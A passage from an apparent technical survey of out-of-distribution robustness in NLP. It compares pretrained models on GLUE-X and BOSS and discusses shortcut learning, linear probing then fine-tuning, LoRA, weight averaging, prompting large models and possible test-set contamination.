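For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on the usual training set for each of eight GLUE tasks, then tested it on data from other sources, using 15 OOD datasets in all. For sentiment, they trained on the short film-review sentences of SST-2 and tested on full-length IMDb reviews and on reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the shopping site Flipkart. The other tasks include NLI, paraphrase detection, sentence similarity and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

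The average OOD score over the eight tasks ranged from 61.16 for GPT-2 to 74.62 for ELECTRA-large. These are eight of the 19 fine-tuned models:

| Pretrained model | Weights (millions) | Average ID score | Average OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 | 79.30 | 61.16 |
| BERT-base | 109 | 82.08 | 64.10 |
| T5-small | 61 | 80.35 | 65.43 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 83.26 | 65.80 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 85.27 | 68.73 |
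| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 87.83 | 71.62 |
| T5-large | 738 | 87.70 | 72.81 |
| ELECTRA-large | 334 | 89.18 | 74.62 |

BERT-base and RoBERTa-base are similar in size, but RoBERTa-base scores 4.6 points higher. It leads on all eight tasks, by between 1.2 and 8.3 points, and no method in BOSS was nearly as consistent. BERT-large has three times as many weights as BERT-base but scores only 1.7 points higher.

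In GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues compared pretrained models and three tuning strategies. They did not test robustness methods of the kind in BOSS, such as data augmentation, adversarial training or reweighting. Their results show how much out-of-distribution performance depends on the choice of model, but not whether a robustness method could improve it as much.

They also measured human performance by having annotators read instructions and a few ID examples, then label 1,000 examples from each OOD dataset. The paper gives the human average as 81.3 in its introduction but 80.14 in its results table, where it is the mean of eight task scores, three of them still provisional. ELECTRA-large therefore scored either 6.7 or 5.5 points below people. The grammar task, where people scored 58.98 and ELECTRA-large 37.85, accounts for nearly half of the smaller gap. ELECTRA-large did slightly better than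 people on sentiment and sentence similarity.

GPT-2 is 19 points behind the lower human figure. Moving from GPT-2 to ELECTRA-large closes about 70% of that gap without any robustness method.

### A larger model and a robustness method on BOSS

BOSS allows a more direct comparison because Yuan and colleagues also used plain fine-tuning on T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. The table shows how much FreeLB and T5-3B each changed the scores relative to the baseline, a smaller model with plain fine-tuning, on the 12 OOD sets that don't test named entity recognition.

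| Task (three OOD sets each) | FreeLB, OOD change | T5-3B, OOD change | T5-3B, ID change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +0.0 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Toxicity | +1.2 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| NLI | +1.4 | +6.4 | +1.2 |
| Question answering | +1.1 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| Average | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.3 |

T5-3B improved on nine of the 12 sets, and FreeLB improved on seven. The difference is clearest on ANLI, where T5-3B reached 45.97% while every robustness method stayed close to chance.

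The toxicity baseline and the ContractNLI scores are doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section. T5-3B's 44.57% on ContractNLI is lower than the 46.29% that a model could probably get by always giving the same answer. Without the four toxicity and ContractNLI test sets, the average gain is 2.7 points for T5-3B and 0.4 for FreeLB, so the larger model's advantage is not due to the doubtful scores.

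Including named entity recognition would reverse the result. T5-3B's average gain over all 15 sets is only 0.7 points, slightly less than FreeLB's 0.9, mainly because it scored 21 points below the baseline on CoNLL. It is reasonable to leave this task out, because the baseline for it was DeBERTa, and Yuan and colleagues had already noted that T5 does badly on the task for lack of a standard way to prompt it. Even on Few-NERD, the dataset it was trained on, T5-3B scored only 46.80, compared with 79.89 for DeBERTa. Still, a developer who chose the biggest model for named entity recognition would have chosen badly.

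The comparison also does not account for compute. T5-3B has about four times as many weights as T5-large and 13 times as many as T5-base, and the preprint is unclear about which of these was the baseline. A larger model needs more compute for every prediction, while FreeLB adds compute only during training. The larger model also hardly helps with tweets, where it scored 50.93%, one point more than the baseline and 40 points less than on Amazon reviews.

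### Why pretraining can make a method redundant

Some robustness methods teach a model what it has already learned from pretraining. For this reason, Wei and Zou expected EDA, their own method, to do little for BERT.

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested EDA on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, using six classification datasets. They also tried back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. Neither technique consistently improved performance, even when training data were scarce, although earlier work had reported strong gains for models without pretraining. In one exception, Bae and colleagues found that EDA improved RoBERTa-large's accuracy on tweets by 8 points when the model was trained on only about 1,700 reviews.

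Pretraining also makes models less sensitive to some shifts. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 models on seven datasets that it split by topic or source, or paired with similar datasets. On a sentence-similarity task, the score of an LSTM, an older recurrent network, fell by more than 35% on OOD data, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. BERT-base, trained on the telephone conversations in MNLI, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The larger shift in the wrong direction was only 0.6 points, which left almost nothing for a robustness method to recover.

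These shifts were mild, the kind that BOSS deliberately excluded. The redundancy argument is much weaker for a model that loses 40 points on tweets, because it clearly did not learn everything it needs from pretraining.

The amount of pretraining text cannot be the whole explanation either. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on only about 3 billion, yet models built on GloVe were less robust. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text and the training objective may also matter, but they did not isolate the effect of either.

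In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models are better at learning from rare counterexamples, which may help explain why they rely less on shortcuts. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, less than 0.2% of the training set. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261.) BERT-base trained on MNLI from random weights scored 49.9% on HANS, the word-overlap test on which guessing gives 50%. With pretraining, BERT-base scored 62.5% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%.

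To check that the counterexamples were responsible, they removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The pretrained models therefore still needed counterexamples to avoid the shortcut, though only a few.

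Like focal loss and debiasing ensembles, this gives counterexamples more influence. Training for longer can have a similar effect. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 passes through the data, its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base model had scored 53.8% on HANS, so the longer plain fine-tuning added almost 9 points.

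But the debiasing gains on HANS came on top of baselines that already scored 61% or 62%, so longer training does not make those methods unnecessary. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned pretrained models on all the data and then again on only the examples that the model had never learned, or had learned and then forgotten. This substantially improved OOD performance for models trained on MNLI, on Quora question pairs and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Pretrained models evidently do not learn everything useful from rare examples on their own, so robustness methods are not completely redundant.

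Pretraining did not help BERT-base on the paraphrase test PAWS, where it scored 36.1% with pretraining and 40.6% without. The Quora training data include only 247 comparable counterexamples, and PAWS sentences are longer and grammatically more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with almost 12,000 examples. A few hundred counterexamples may therefore be far too few for some shortcuts, even if they are enough for others.

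### What in-distribution accuracy predicts

Across the 19 models in GLUE-X, average ID and OOD scores have a correlation of 0.96. On a straight line fitted to these scores, each additional ID point goes with about 1.2 additional OOD points. RoBERTa-base lies almost exactly on the line, so it has practically no effective robustness by this measure, but a user still gets 4.6 more OOD points from it than from BERT-base. The largest exception to the trend is T5-small, 2.6 points above the line.

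Results on individual tasks are less regular. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher ID scores tended to have lower OOD scores. T5-small scored 71.63 on the task's OOD sets, while RoBERTa-large scored only 65.19.

On BOSS, the relation takes the different shapes already mentioned, from straight lines to a V. Yuan and colleagues, who plotted results for small, base and large versions of T5 and DeBERTa, also proposed an explanation for each shape:

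| Pattern | Where it occurred | As ID performance rises | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sentiment, named entities, two toxicity sets | OOD performance rises steadily, but by less | What the model learns about the task carries over |
| Bent line | Question answering | OOD performance rises slowly, then quickly | The model learns shortcuts first and the task later |
| V shape | NLI | OOD performance falls, then rises | Middling models rely on word overlap, and stronger ones get past it |
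| Falling line | AdvCivil | OOD performance falls throughout | The attack removed the shortcuts on which the model relies |

T5-3B, which was not part of these plots, fits the bent line and the V shape well. It gained 1.2 points on MNLI and 9.8 on ANLI. It also gained 1.2 points on SQuAD and 6.3 on AdvQA, SQuAD's adversarial counterpart. Past the turning point, a small ID improvement can come with a large OOD one. SearchQA is a counterexample, since T5-3B scored 2.7 points below the baseline there even though the SearchQA curve bends more sharply than those of the other two question-answering sets.

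The patterns are less regular than their names suggest. For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues fitted two lines, a shallow one mostly for T5-small and a steeper one for the larger models. They also removed outliers by hand to make the fits clearer. Their explanations for the patterns are plausible conjectures, and the experiments that produced the curves did not measure how much each model relied on shortcuts.

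If OOD performance follows ID performance, a method that leaves ID accuracy unchanged will probably leave OOD accuracy unchanged too. FreeLB, label smoothing and focal loss roughly fit this pattern in BOSS. To improve OOD accuracy, a method has to either raise ID accuracy as well or raise OOD accuracy above what ID accuracy predicts.

The trend describes ordinary models and doesn't limit how far a method can lift a model above it. Confidence regularization, for instance, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 8 points and left its MNLI accuracy almost unchanged. Relying on the trend can even be harmful, because on AdvCivil, or on the falling side of the V, a developer who picks the model with the best ID score will tend to pick one with a worse OOD score.

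A related hypothesis is that models which need less labelled data to reach a given ID accuracy are also more robust. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that this holds for some tasks and some ways of improving a model but not for others.

### Better training data

A developer who has to use a particular pretrained model can still change the training set, which can help as much as a sophisticated method. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning on a larger set of ordinary film reviews achieved about three quarters of SALAD's gain on SST-2.

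More data helps less if the new examples repeat the old patterns. MNLI has 393,000 training pairs, and another 100,000 of the same kind would probably add only about 200 counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut. *WANLI* (2022) instead identified challenging patterns in MNLI and had GPT-3 write new pairs with similar patterns. Crowd workers then revised and evaluated these pairs rather than writing their own.

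Suppose MNLI contains the pair "The editor thanked the author" and "The author thanked the editor", with the label "neither". GPT-3 might respond with "The coach praised the captain" and "The captain praised the coach". If GPT-3 labeled the new pair an entailment, a worker would correct the label. EDA offers little of the variety that GPT-3 adds or the label reliability that the worker adds.

The finished dataset has about 103,000 training pairs, roughly a quarter as many as MNLI. *WANLI* concludes from the dataset's usefulness that asking people to revise and evaluate examples uses their skills better at scale than asking them to write freely. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' finding that rare counterexamples have a disproportionate effect, and with Joshi and He's finding that more varied edits improve accuracy on MNLI.

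Better data and a robustness method are hard to distinguish here, because WANLI starts from an existing dataset and adds generated text, much as SALAD does. Its results compare one way of changing the data with others, so they are not evidence against robustness methods in general. They support the narrower claim that new, checked examples can do more than automatic edits or a different loss on the same examples. WANLI also requires paying workers, which EDA and FreeLB do not.

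Existing datasets can also make training data more varied. Tu and colleagues trained one model on several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. A model meant for MNLI could also train on SNLI or Quora question pairs. With suitable additional datasets, this significantly improved accuracy on the shortcut tests without lowering ID accuracy, mainly because the model made better use of the counterexamples in the original training set. For the developer with 30,000 product reviews, adding a second public sentiment dataset might therefore be more worthwhile than a new loss function, although this would no longer be single-source generalization.

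### Model comparisons change several things at once

Replacing BERT with ELECTRA changes the training objective as well as the weights, and replacing it with T5 changes the architecture too. GLUE-X can therefore show that the choice of pretrained model matters, but not why. BERT and RoBERTa allow a more controlled comparison because they share an architecture, and RoBERTa's pretraining used about ten times as much text. The next table combines the GLUE-X averages with Tu and colleagues' results on HANS and PAWS.

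| Change of pretrained model | GLUE-X, OOD | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weights: BERT-base to BERT-large | +1.7 | +8.9 | +4.0 |
| More weights: RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large | +2.9 | +3.0 | −3.1 |
| More text: BERT-base to RoBERTa-base | +4.6 | +11.6 | +6.5 |
| More text: BERT-large to RoBERTa-large | +5.8 | +5.7 | −0.6 |

Switching from BERT to RoBERTa, at either size, improved the GLUE-X average more than moving from base to large did. Both changes helped a lot on HANS. The PAWS results show no clear pattern, partly because RoBERTa-large's scores varied greatly between training runs. This comparison can't isolate the effect of more pretraining text because BERT and RoBERTa also differ in other ways, though Hendrycks and colleagues call the amount of text one of the largest differences.

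Yang and colleagues concluded that the type of model may matter more than its size, partly because the relative drop from ID to OOD performance is similar for T5-small (18.6%), T5-base (18.5%) and T5-large (17.0%). But the OOD scores of the three models are 65.4, 70.1 and 72.8, so the largest scores about 7 points higher than the smallest. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise found that larger BERT models did not narrow the gap between ID and OOD performance. Both findings are compatible with a benefit from size, because a larger model can improve on both kinds of data without narrowing the gap.

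The number of weights is a poor guide to robustness across model families. ALBERT-base, with 12 million weights, has a higher OOD average on GLUE-X than DistilBERT, with 66 million (65.3 versus 61.9). DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT trained to imitate it, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that this kind of compression can reduce robustness. A developer who needs a small model should compare candidates on OOD data instead of assuming that similar ID scores or sizes mean similar robustness.

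A developer can also combine a strong pretrained model with a robustness method such as RoAST. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on entailment under distribution shift, replacing BERT-large with ELECTRA-large raised accuracy by 6.0 points with plain fine-tuning, while RoAST raised it by at most 1.6 points on any model. On sentiment, the method mattered more. ALBERT-xxlarge had the lowest OOD accuracy of the six models with plain fine-tuning, but with RoAST it beat all the plainly fine-tuned models.

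## The case for changing how the pretrained model is adapted

A stronger pretrained model helps on unfamiliar text only if its useful knowledge survives fine-tuning. Some researchers think plain fine-tuning destroys part of that knowledge. They would train the new output layer first, change fewer weights, or change none and describe the task in a prompt. On text, gentler fine-tuning has so far brought only small gains. Prompting a large model produced much bigger OOD gains in BOSS, but on data like the training set it did worse than plain fine-tuning, and some of the test examples may have been in the large model's training data.

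### How a random output layer distorts features

A classifier consists of a pretrained network, which turns a text into a list of numbers called features, and an output layer, or head, which turns the features into a score for each label. Pretraining provides no head for labels such as "positive" and "negative", so conventional fine-tuning starts with a random one and trains both parts at once. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that starting with a random head distorts the pretrained features and hurts performance on out-of-distribution data.

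They analyse a simple linear model. If $x$ describes the input, $B$ computes one feature and $v$ is the head, the score is $vBx$. For a training example with target $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$2\,(vBx - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

Each training input $x$ changes the rows of $B$ only by multiples of $x$. Training therefore does not change the feature $Bu$ for a new input $u$ that is orthogonal to every training input ($x^\top u = 0$).

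Suppose a pretrained feature measures praise. It responds with a strength of 1 to "sturdy", which occurs in the product reviews, and also to "gripping", which does not. The right score for either word is 2, so a head of 2 would solve the task without any change to the feature. If the head starts at 0, plain fine-tuning takes a different course:

1. The score for "sturdy" is too low, so training raises the head.
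2. Training also raises the feature's response to "sturdy", because this reduces the same error.
3. The response to "gripping" stays at 1, because no training review contains the word.
4. Training stops when the head times the response to "sturdy" equals 2. With very small steps, this happens at a head of 1.25 and a response of 1.60.

The head now suits the altered response and is too small for the unaltered one, so "gripping" scores 1.25 instead of 2. If a film review also contains a complaint worth −1.5, its total is −0.25 instead of +0.5, and the classifier labels a favourable review negative.

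Linear probing avoids this by freezing the pretrained network and training only the head, which reaches 2 in the example and gives both words the right score. But if the pretrained features are imperfect, linear probing cannot correct them, and accuracy is lower even on familiar data. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains the head on frozen features, then unfreezes the network and continues training from that head. In the example, the error is already zero when the second stage begins, so the features do not change.

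For this linear model, Kumar and colleagues prove that probing has no OOD error when the pretrained features are perfect and the new inputs differ enough from the training data. They prove that under the same conditions, fine-tuning from a random head has OOD error throughout training, so stopping early would not remove it. They also prove that fine-tuning does better than probing on ID data when the features contain errors.

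They then tested the idea on image classifiers, with six training sets and ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs.

| Training method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probing then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Probing beat plain fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. The other two were close copies of the training distribution, where the theory predicts no advantage for probing. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD test accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, plain fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing.

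Their feature measurements support the explanation less firmly. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but only slightly less, and in the linear model they would not move at all. The theory also requires good pretrained features. With an older, weaker pretrained image model, fine-tuning could do better than probing on OOD data too.

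### Probing and two-stage tuning on text

The advantage of probing did not carry over to NLI. In GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on MNLI with each of the three procedures. Probing alone had relatively low accuracy on both ID and OOD data. LP-FT did slightly better than plain fine-tuning on OOD data.

They suggest that frozen features are a greater handicap in language tasks, which are generally more complex. NLI makes this plausible. A feature that measures praise may be enough to classify a review, but to tell "The editor thanked the author" from "The author thanked the editor", the features must represent who did what in each sentence and how the two sentences relate. Pretraining by predicting missing words may not encode that comparison in a form that a single output layer can use. This test covers only one task and one pretrained model, so probing might do better on a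 simpler task such as sentiment.

Probing does not reliably beat fine-tuning on images either. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on one of six domains from the DomainNet collection, such as clip art or photographs, and tested it on the others. Linear probing averaged 61% OOD, and full fine-tuning averaged 73%. Kumar and colleagues also used DomainNet but found the opposite, with 79.7% for probing and 55.5% for fine-tuning. The two experiments used different pretrained models, and Kumar and colleagues trained on a fairly small version of the collection, with about 20,000 images. Li and colleagues also report the highest score reached during training, which a developer could not identify without OOD data. Still, such a reversal on related data means that probing's advantage depends heavily on the pretrained model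 and the training set.

The evidence for LP-FT is more consistent. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) used RoBERTa-base on 13 text-classification datasets, including the four sentiment datasets in BOSS. They report that LP-FT outperformed plain fine-tuning on both ID and OOD data, and offer a second explanation for its effect.

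For small weight changes, they approximate the change in a text's features during training as

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta \sum_{i} \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i$$

Here $V_0$ is the head at the start of fine-tuning, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\Theta$ measures how much an update on example $x_i$ affects $x$, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. A head that already predicts well makes $\delta_i$ small. This is close to the original argument by Kumar and colleagues.

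A larger head can also correct the label scores with less movement in the features. The features change in proportion to $V_0$, but the resulting change in the scores varies with its square, because the head multiplies the features again. On RTE, probing increased the size of the head from 0.78 to 31.0, a factor of about 40, so the same change in scores would require about a fortieth of the feature movement if everything else were equal.

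A large head also produces extreme scores, which can make a model overconfident. On RTE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21.7% after LP-FT and 21.2% after plain fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one suitable number, reduced the gaps to 5.5% and 5.1% without changing which label scored highest. The approximation covers only small weight changes during one pass through the data, and real fine-tuning often goes further.

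Many language models can also be fine-tuned without a random head. A developer can write a template such as "The lid cracked within a week. It was ___" and train the model to fill the gap with "terrible" for a negative review. The model then uses its existing output layer for predicting words. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites two studies in which fine-tuned language models generalized well to OOD data, and notes that both used such templates. The two studies' results are therefore not directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues.

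The same applies to BOSS. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5 with manual templates on four of the five tasks and used a conventional output layer only for named entity recognition. The 41-point drop from Amazon reviews to tweets occurred without a randomly initialized head, so LP-FT could not have removed its cause. Fine-tuning may still have damaged the features in other ways.

### Training fewer weights

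If changes to the pretrained weights are harmful, a developer could limit those changes directly. The talk *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* argues for this approach for several parts of a model, such as the embedding layer or a prefix. A prefix is a set of trainable vectors placed before the text while the network stays fixed.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a widely used method of this kind. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ with $q$ rows and $s$ columns and learns an addition to it:

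$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has $q$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $s$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $q$ and $s$. For a 768-by-768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, LoRA with $r = 8$ trains only 12,288 numbers, or 2.1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

Training few parameters does not guarantee a small change to the model, because LoRA's update $BA$ can contain large values. LoRA also needs a head, and if the head is randomly initialized, the original problem remains. On RTE, Tomihari and Sato found that probing before LoRA reduced the measured change in features from 10.6 to 4.6. Their theory implies that, with suitable settings, LoRA training closely resembles full fine-tuning, so any protection would have to come from the settings rather than from low rank itself.

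In the image experiments by Li and colleagues, LoRA and four other methods that train few weights had OOD scores similar to those of full fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues found no significant robustness gain from such methods in question answering. In BOSS, training fewer weights mostly moved a model along the same curve of ID against OOD performance as changing its size or training time, and did not raise OOD performance above that curve. LoRA saves memory and storage, which may be reason enough to use it, but these results give little reason to expect it to improve accuracy on tweets.

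### Averaging the old and new weights

Another remedy lets fine-tuning run as usual and then moves the weights part of the way back. If $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights and $\theta_{ft}$ the fine-tuned ones, the final model uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{ft}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the pretrained one. The result is a single model of the original size, so prediction takes no more compute than before. With LoRA, averaging the matrices is the same as using $W_0 + \alpha BA$, which shrinks the learned addition.

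In the earlier example, the pretrained model with a probed head of 2 responds to both "sturdy" and "gripping" with a strength of 1. The fine-tuned model has a head of 1.25 and responses of 1.60 and 1. Averaging the two models gives a head of 1.62 and responses of 1.30 and 1. The score for "sturdy" becomes 2.11, which is slightly too high, and the score for "gripping" rises from 1.25 to 1.62. Averaging therefore loses a little accuracy on familiar text but gains more on unfamiliar text.

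This works only if the pretrained model can already do the task to some extent. If its head were still zero, averaging would halve the fine-tuned head, and both words would score less than 1. A developer must therefore probe first, or use a model that can perform the task from a template or an instruction. Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult, because accuracy on ID validation data will tend to be highest for values near 1, and a developer with a single source has no OOD data to justify a lower value.

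Weight averaging became known mainly through image classifiers, and its value for text is less certain. The closest evidence comes from the RoAST experiments, which tested a method with a similar purpose, a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. This penalty was the best method on entailment under distribution shift, but it beat plain fine-tuning by only 0.7 points.

### Leaving the weights unchanged

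Prompting best preserves pretrained knowledge because it changes none of the model's weights. In zero-shot prompting, the developer gives the model an instruction and the text to classify. In-context learning adds a few labelled examples to the prompt, but nearly all of the 30,000 labelled product reviews would still go unused.

Yuan and colleagues tried this on BOSS in 2023 with several models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The prompts contained examples from each task's training set, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment. The table gives the ID score and the average of the three OOD scores for each task.

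| Task | ID: fine-tuned | ID: text-davinci-003 | ID: gpt-3.5-turbo | OOD: fine-tuned | OOD: text-davinci-003 | OOD: gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 57.5 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 78.2 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 71.2 | 68.1 | 45.5 | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 48.6 | 40.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 43.7 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 | 55.1 |
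| Average | 88.4 | 73.0 | 67.8 | 53.5 | 60.9 | 58.2 |

Text-davinci-003 scored lower than the fine-tuned model on all five ID sets but higher on nine of the 15 OOD sets. On MNLI it scored 71.21, against 89.40 for the fine-tuned model, and on DynaSent it scored 74.88, against 47.38. Its average OOD gain was 7.3 points, compared with 0.9 for FreeLB. Without toxicity and ContractNLI, where the scores are most doubtful, the average gains on the remaining 11 OOD sets were 6.0 points for text-davinci-003 and 0.6 for FreeLB.

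For the developer with the product reviews, the better choice depends on the text the classifier will receive. The prompted model was 6.3 points less accurate on product reviews but 19.0 points more accurate on tweets. If the classifier received only those two kinds of text, prompting would be more accurate overall once tweets made up more than a quarter of it. On film-review sentences, the prompted model was only 2.1 points more accurate.

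Prompting did not beat fine-tuning everywhere, even on OOD data. Text-davinci-003 scored 10 points lower than fine-tuning on WANLI, 9 lower on NewsQA and 12 lower on the Reuters news in CoNLL. Gpt-3.5-turbo beat fine-tuning on only seven of the 15 OOD sets. Yuan and colleagues recommended fine-tuned models for ID data and large prompted models for OOD data. The OOD advice holds for their averages but not for every task.

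AdvCivil also exaggerates the success of prompting. T0-3B, a smaller model given only instructions, classified 10.6% of Civil Comments and 80.9% of AdvCivil correctly. LLaMA-7B, prompted with examples, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores add up to about 100% on each dataset, as they would if T0-3B called nearly every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B called nearly every comment harmless. About four fifths of AdvCivil would then be toxic, and gpt-3.5-turbo's score of 80.6%, 30 points above fine-tuning, would be no better than always answering "toxic".

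Leaving the weights unchanged helped only when the model could already do the task. LLaMA-7B with examples in its prompt beat the fine-tuned baseline on three of the 15 OOD sets. On the named-entity data it scored below 1%, and T0-3B and T5-3B scored zero, which suggests they did not produce answers in the required form.

Yuan and colleagues ran T5-3B both with instructions alone and after fine-tuning on all the data, which directly tests whether fine-tuning does more harm than good. Fine-tuning improved the model's score on 13 of the 15 OOD sets, and on tweets the score rose from 34.3% to 50.9%. The two exceptions were AdvCivil and ContractNLI, where a model can apparently score well by giving the same answer every time. Fine-tuning may have distorted some of T5-3B's features, but learning about the tasks helped the model far more than any distortion hurt it.

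The examples in the prompt explain only part of text-davinci-003's advantage. With instructions alone, it scored 70.1 on DynaSent and 66.9 on tweets. Adding examples raised its average OOD score from 56.0 to 60.9, with the largest improvement on named entities, where the answer format is hardest to describe. For ten OOD sets, Yuan and colleagues also replaced the ID examples with examples from the test set's own source. text-davinci-003 did worse on seven of the ten, which suggests that examples don't mainly teach the model about the target distribution. It improved on two of the question-answering sets, perhaps because the new examples showed it the expected answer style and length.

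Awadalla and colleagues likewise found that prompted question-answering models had higher effective robustness than fully fine-tuned ones. In BOSS, the better of the prompted models also answered more questions correctly than fine-tuned models on many OOD sets, which is more useful to a developer than higher effective robustness.

### Possible exposure to the test sets

The prompted models' OOD scores may partly reflect earlier exposure to the test data. The BOSS datasets were public, and text-davinci-003 was trained on a huge collection of text that outsiders could not inspect. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which datasets were OOD for the large models. They say the only distribution shift they can be certain of is one in time, which requires test data released after a model's training data ends.

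Exposure can take several forms, with different consequences:

- The model may have seen ordinary tweets. This is useful general knowledge and would help with next month's tweets as well.
- It may have seen the test sentences without their labels. That can make their wording more familiar, though it does not reveal the answers.
- It may have seen the sentences together with their labels. A correct answer could then come from memory and would say nothing about new text.

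The third kind of exposure could account for text-davinci-003's entire advantage over the fine-tuned model if it had memorized enough test questions and answered all of those correctly. To reach its reported scores this way, it would have had to memorize 52% of DynaSent, 38% of the SemEval tweets and 8% of the film-review sentences. Exposure could easily explain the small gain on film reviews. The gain on DynaSent is harder to explain this way, but nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that explanation.

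The weak MNLI score is some evidence against widespread memorization. MNLI is older and very widely used, so its labelled examples had more chances to enter the pretraining text than DynaSent's. If text-davinci-003 had memorized public benchmarks in general, it should have scored above 71% on MNLI. It may still have memorized particular datasets.

*ThinkBench* (2025) later looked for exposure by rewriting reasoning problems. Every model it tested scored lower on the new versions, a decline it attributes to earlier contact with the originals. Rewriting could also have made the problems harder, but one comparison partly addresses this. For most models, the decline was much smaller on problems from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on a larger set that included earlier editions, which the models were more likely to have seen. The 2024 edition has only 30 problems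 and each model took the test once, so a single answer changes a score by more than three points.

Exposure also makes OOD hard to define for a prompted model. The Amazon reviews in BOSS are ID for a classifier trained on them, but text-davinci-003 had no such training. Its sentiment score fell by 11 points from the Amazon reviews to the OOD sets, compared with 33 for the fine-tuned model. The drop was smaller partly because text-davinci-003 scored lower on the Amazon reviews to begin with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail under another kind of shift.

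That book-length theory also counts the prompt format and the scoring rule as part of the test distribution. If a prompted model correctly answers "mostly favourable", a program that accepts only "positive" may still mark it wrong. Kumar and Mishra list other changes that can affect a large model's answers, including paraphrasing the instruction and reordering the options. A prompted classifier may therefore perform better on tweets than a fine-tuned one but be more sensitive to how its developer words the request.

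### Newer work on large models

The models in the BOSS experiment are now several generations old, so its scores don't show what prompting can do today. Newer models would probably do better on many of these datasets, but their higher scores would be even harder to interpret because the public test sets have had three more years to enter training data.

Robustness methods and prompting can also work together. *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and searches for an instruction that works well even under an unfavourable mix of test cases. If $p$ is the instruction, $u(p,x)$ its success on input $x$ and $P$ the distribution of evaluation examples, the aim is

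$$\max_{p}\; \min_{Q:\, D(Q\|P)\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[u(p,x)\big]$$

$D$ measures how far the distribution $Q$ departs from $P$. Group DRO protects the worst of several known groups, while this search protects against every distribution within a chosen distance and needs no group labels. Its accuracy on a sentiment task was 99%, compared with 93% for a search that optimized average success. Accuracy also rose from 82% to 92% on sorting things into categories and from 46% to 55% on finding rhymes. The reported shifts are mainly changes in phrasing between validation and test data, and the baseline is another way of choosing a prompt, so these gains provide little evidence about a move from product reviews to tweets or about fine-tuned classifiers.

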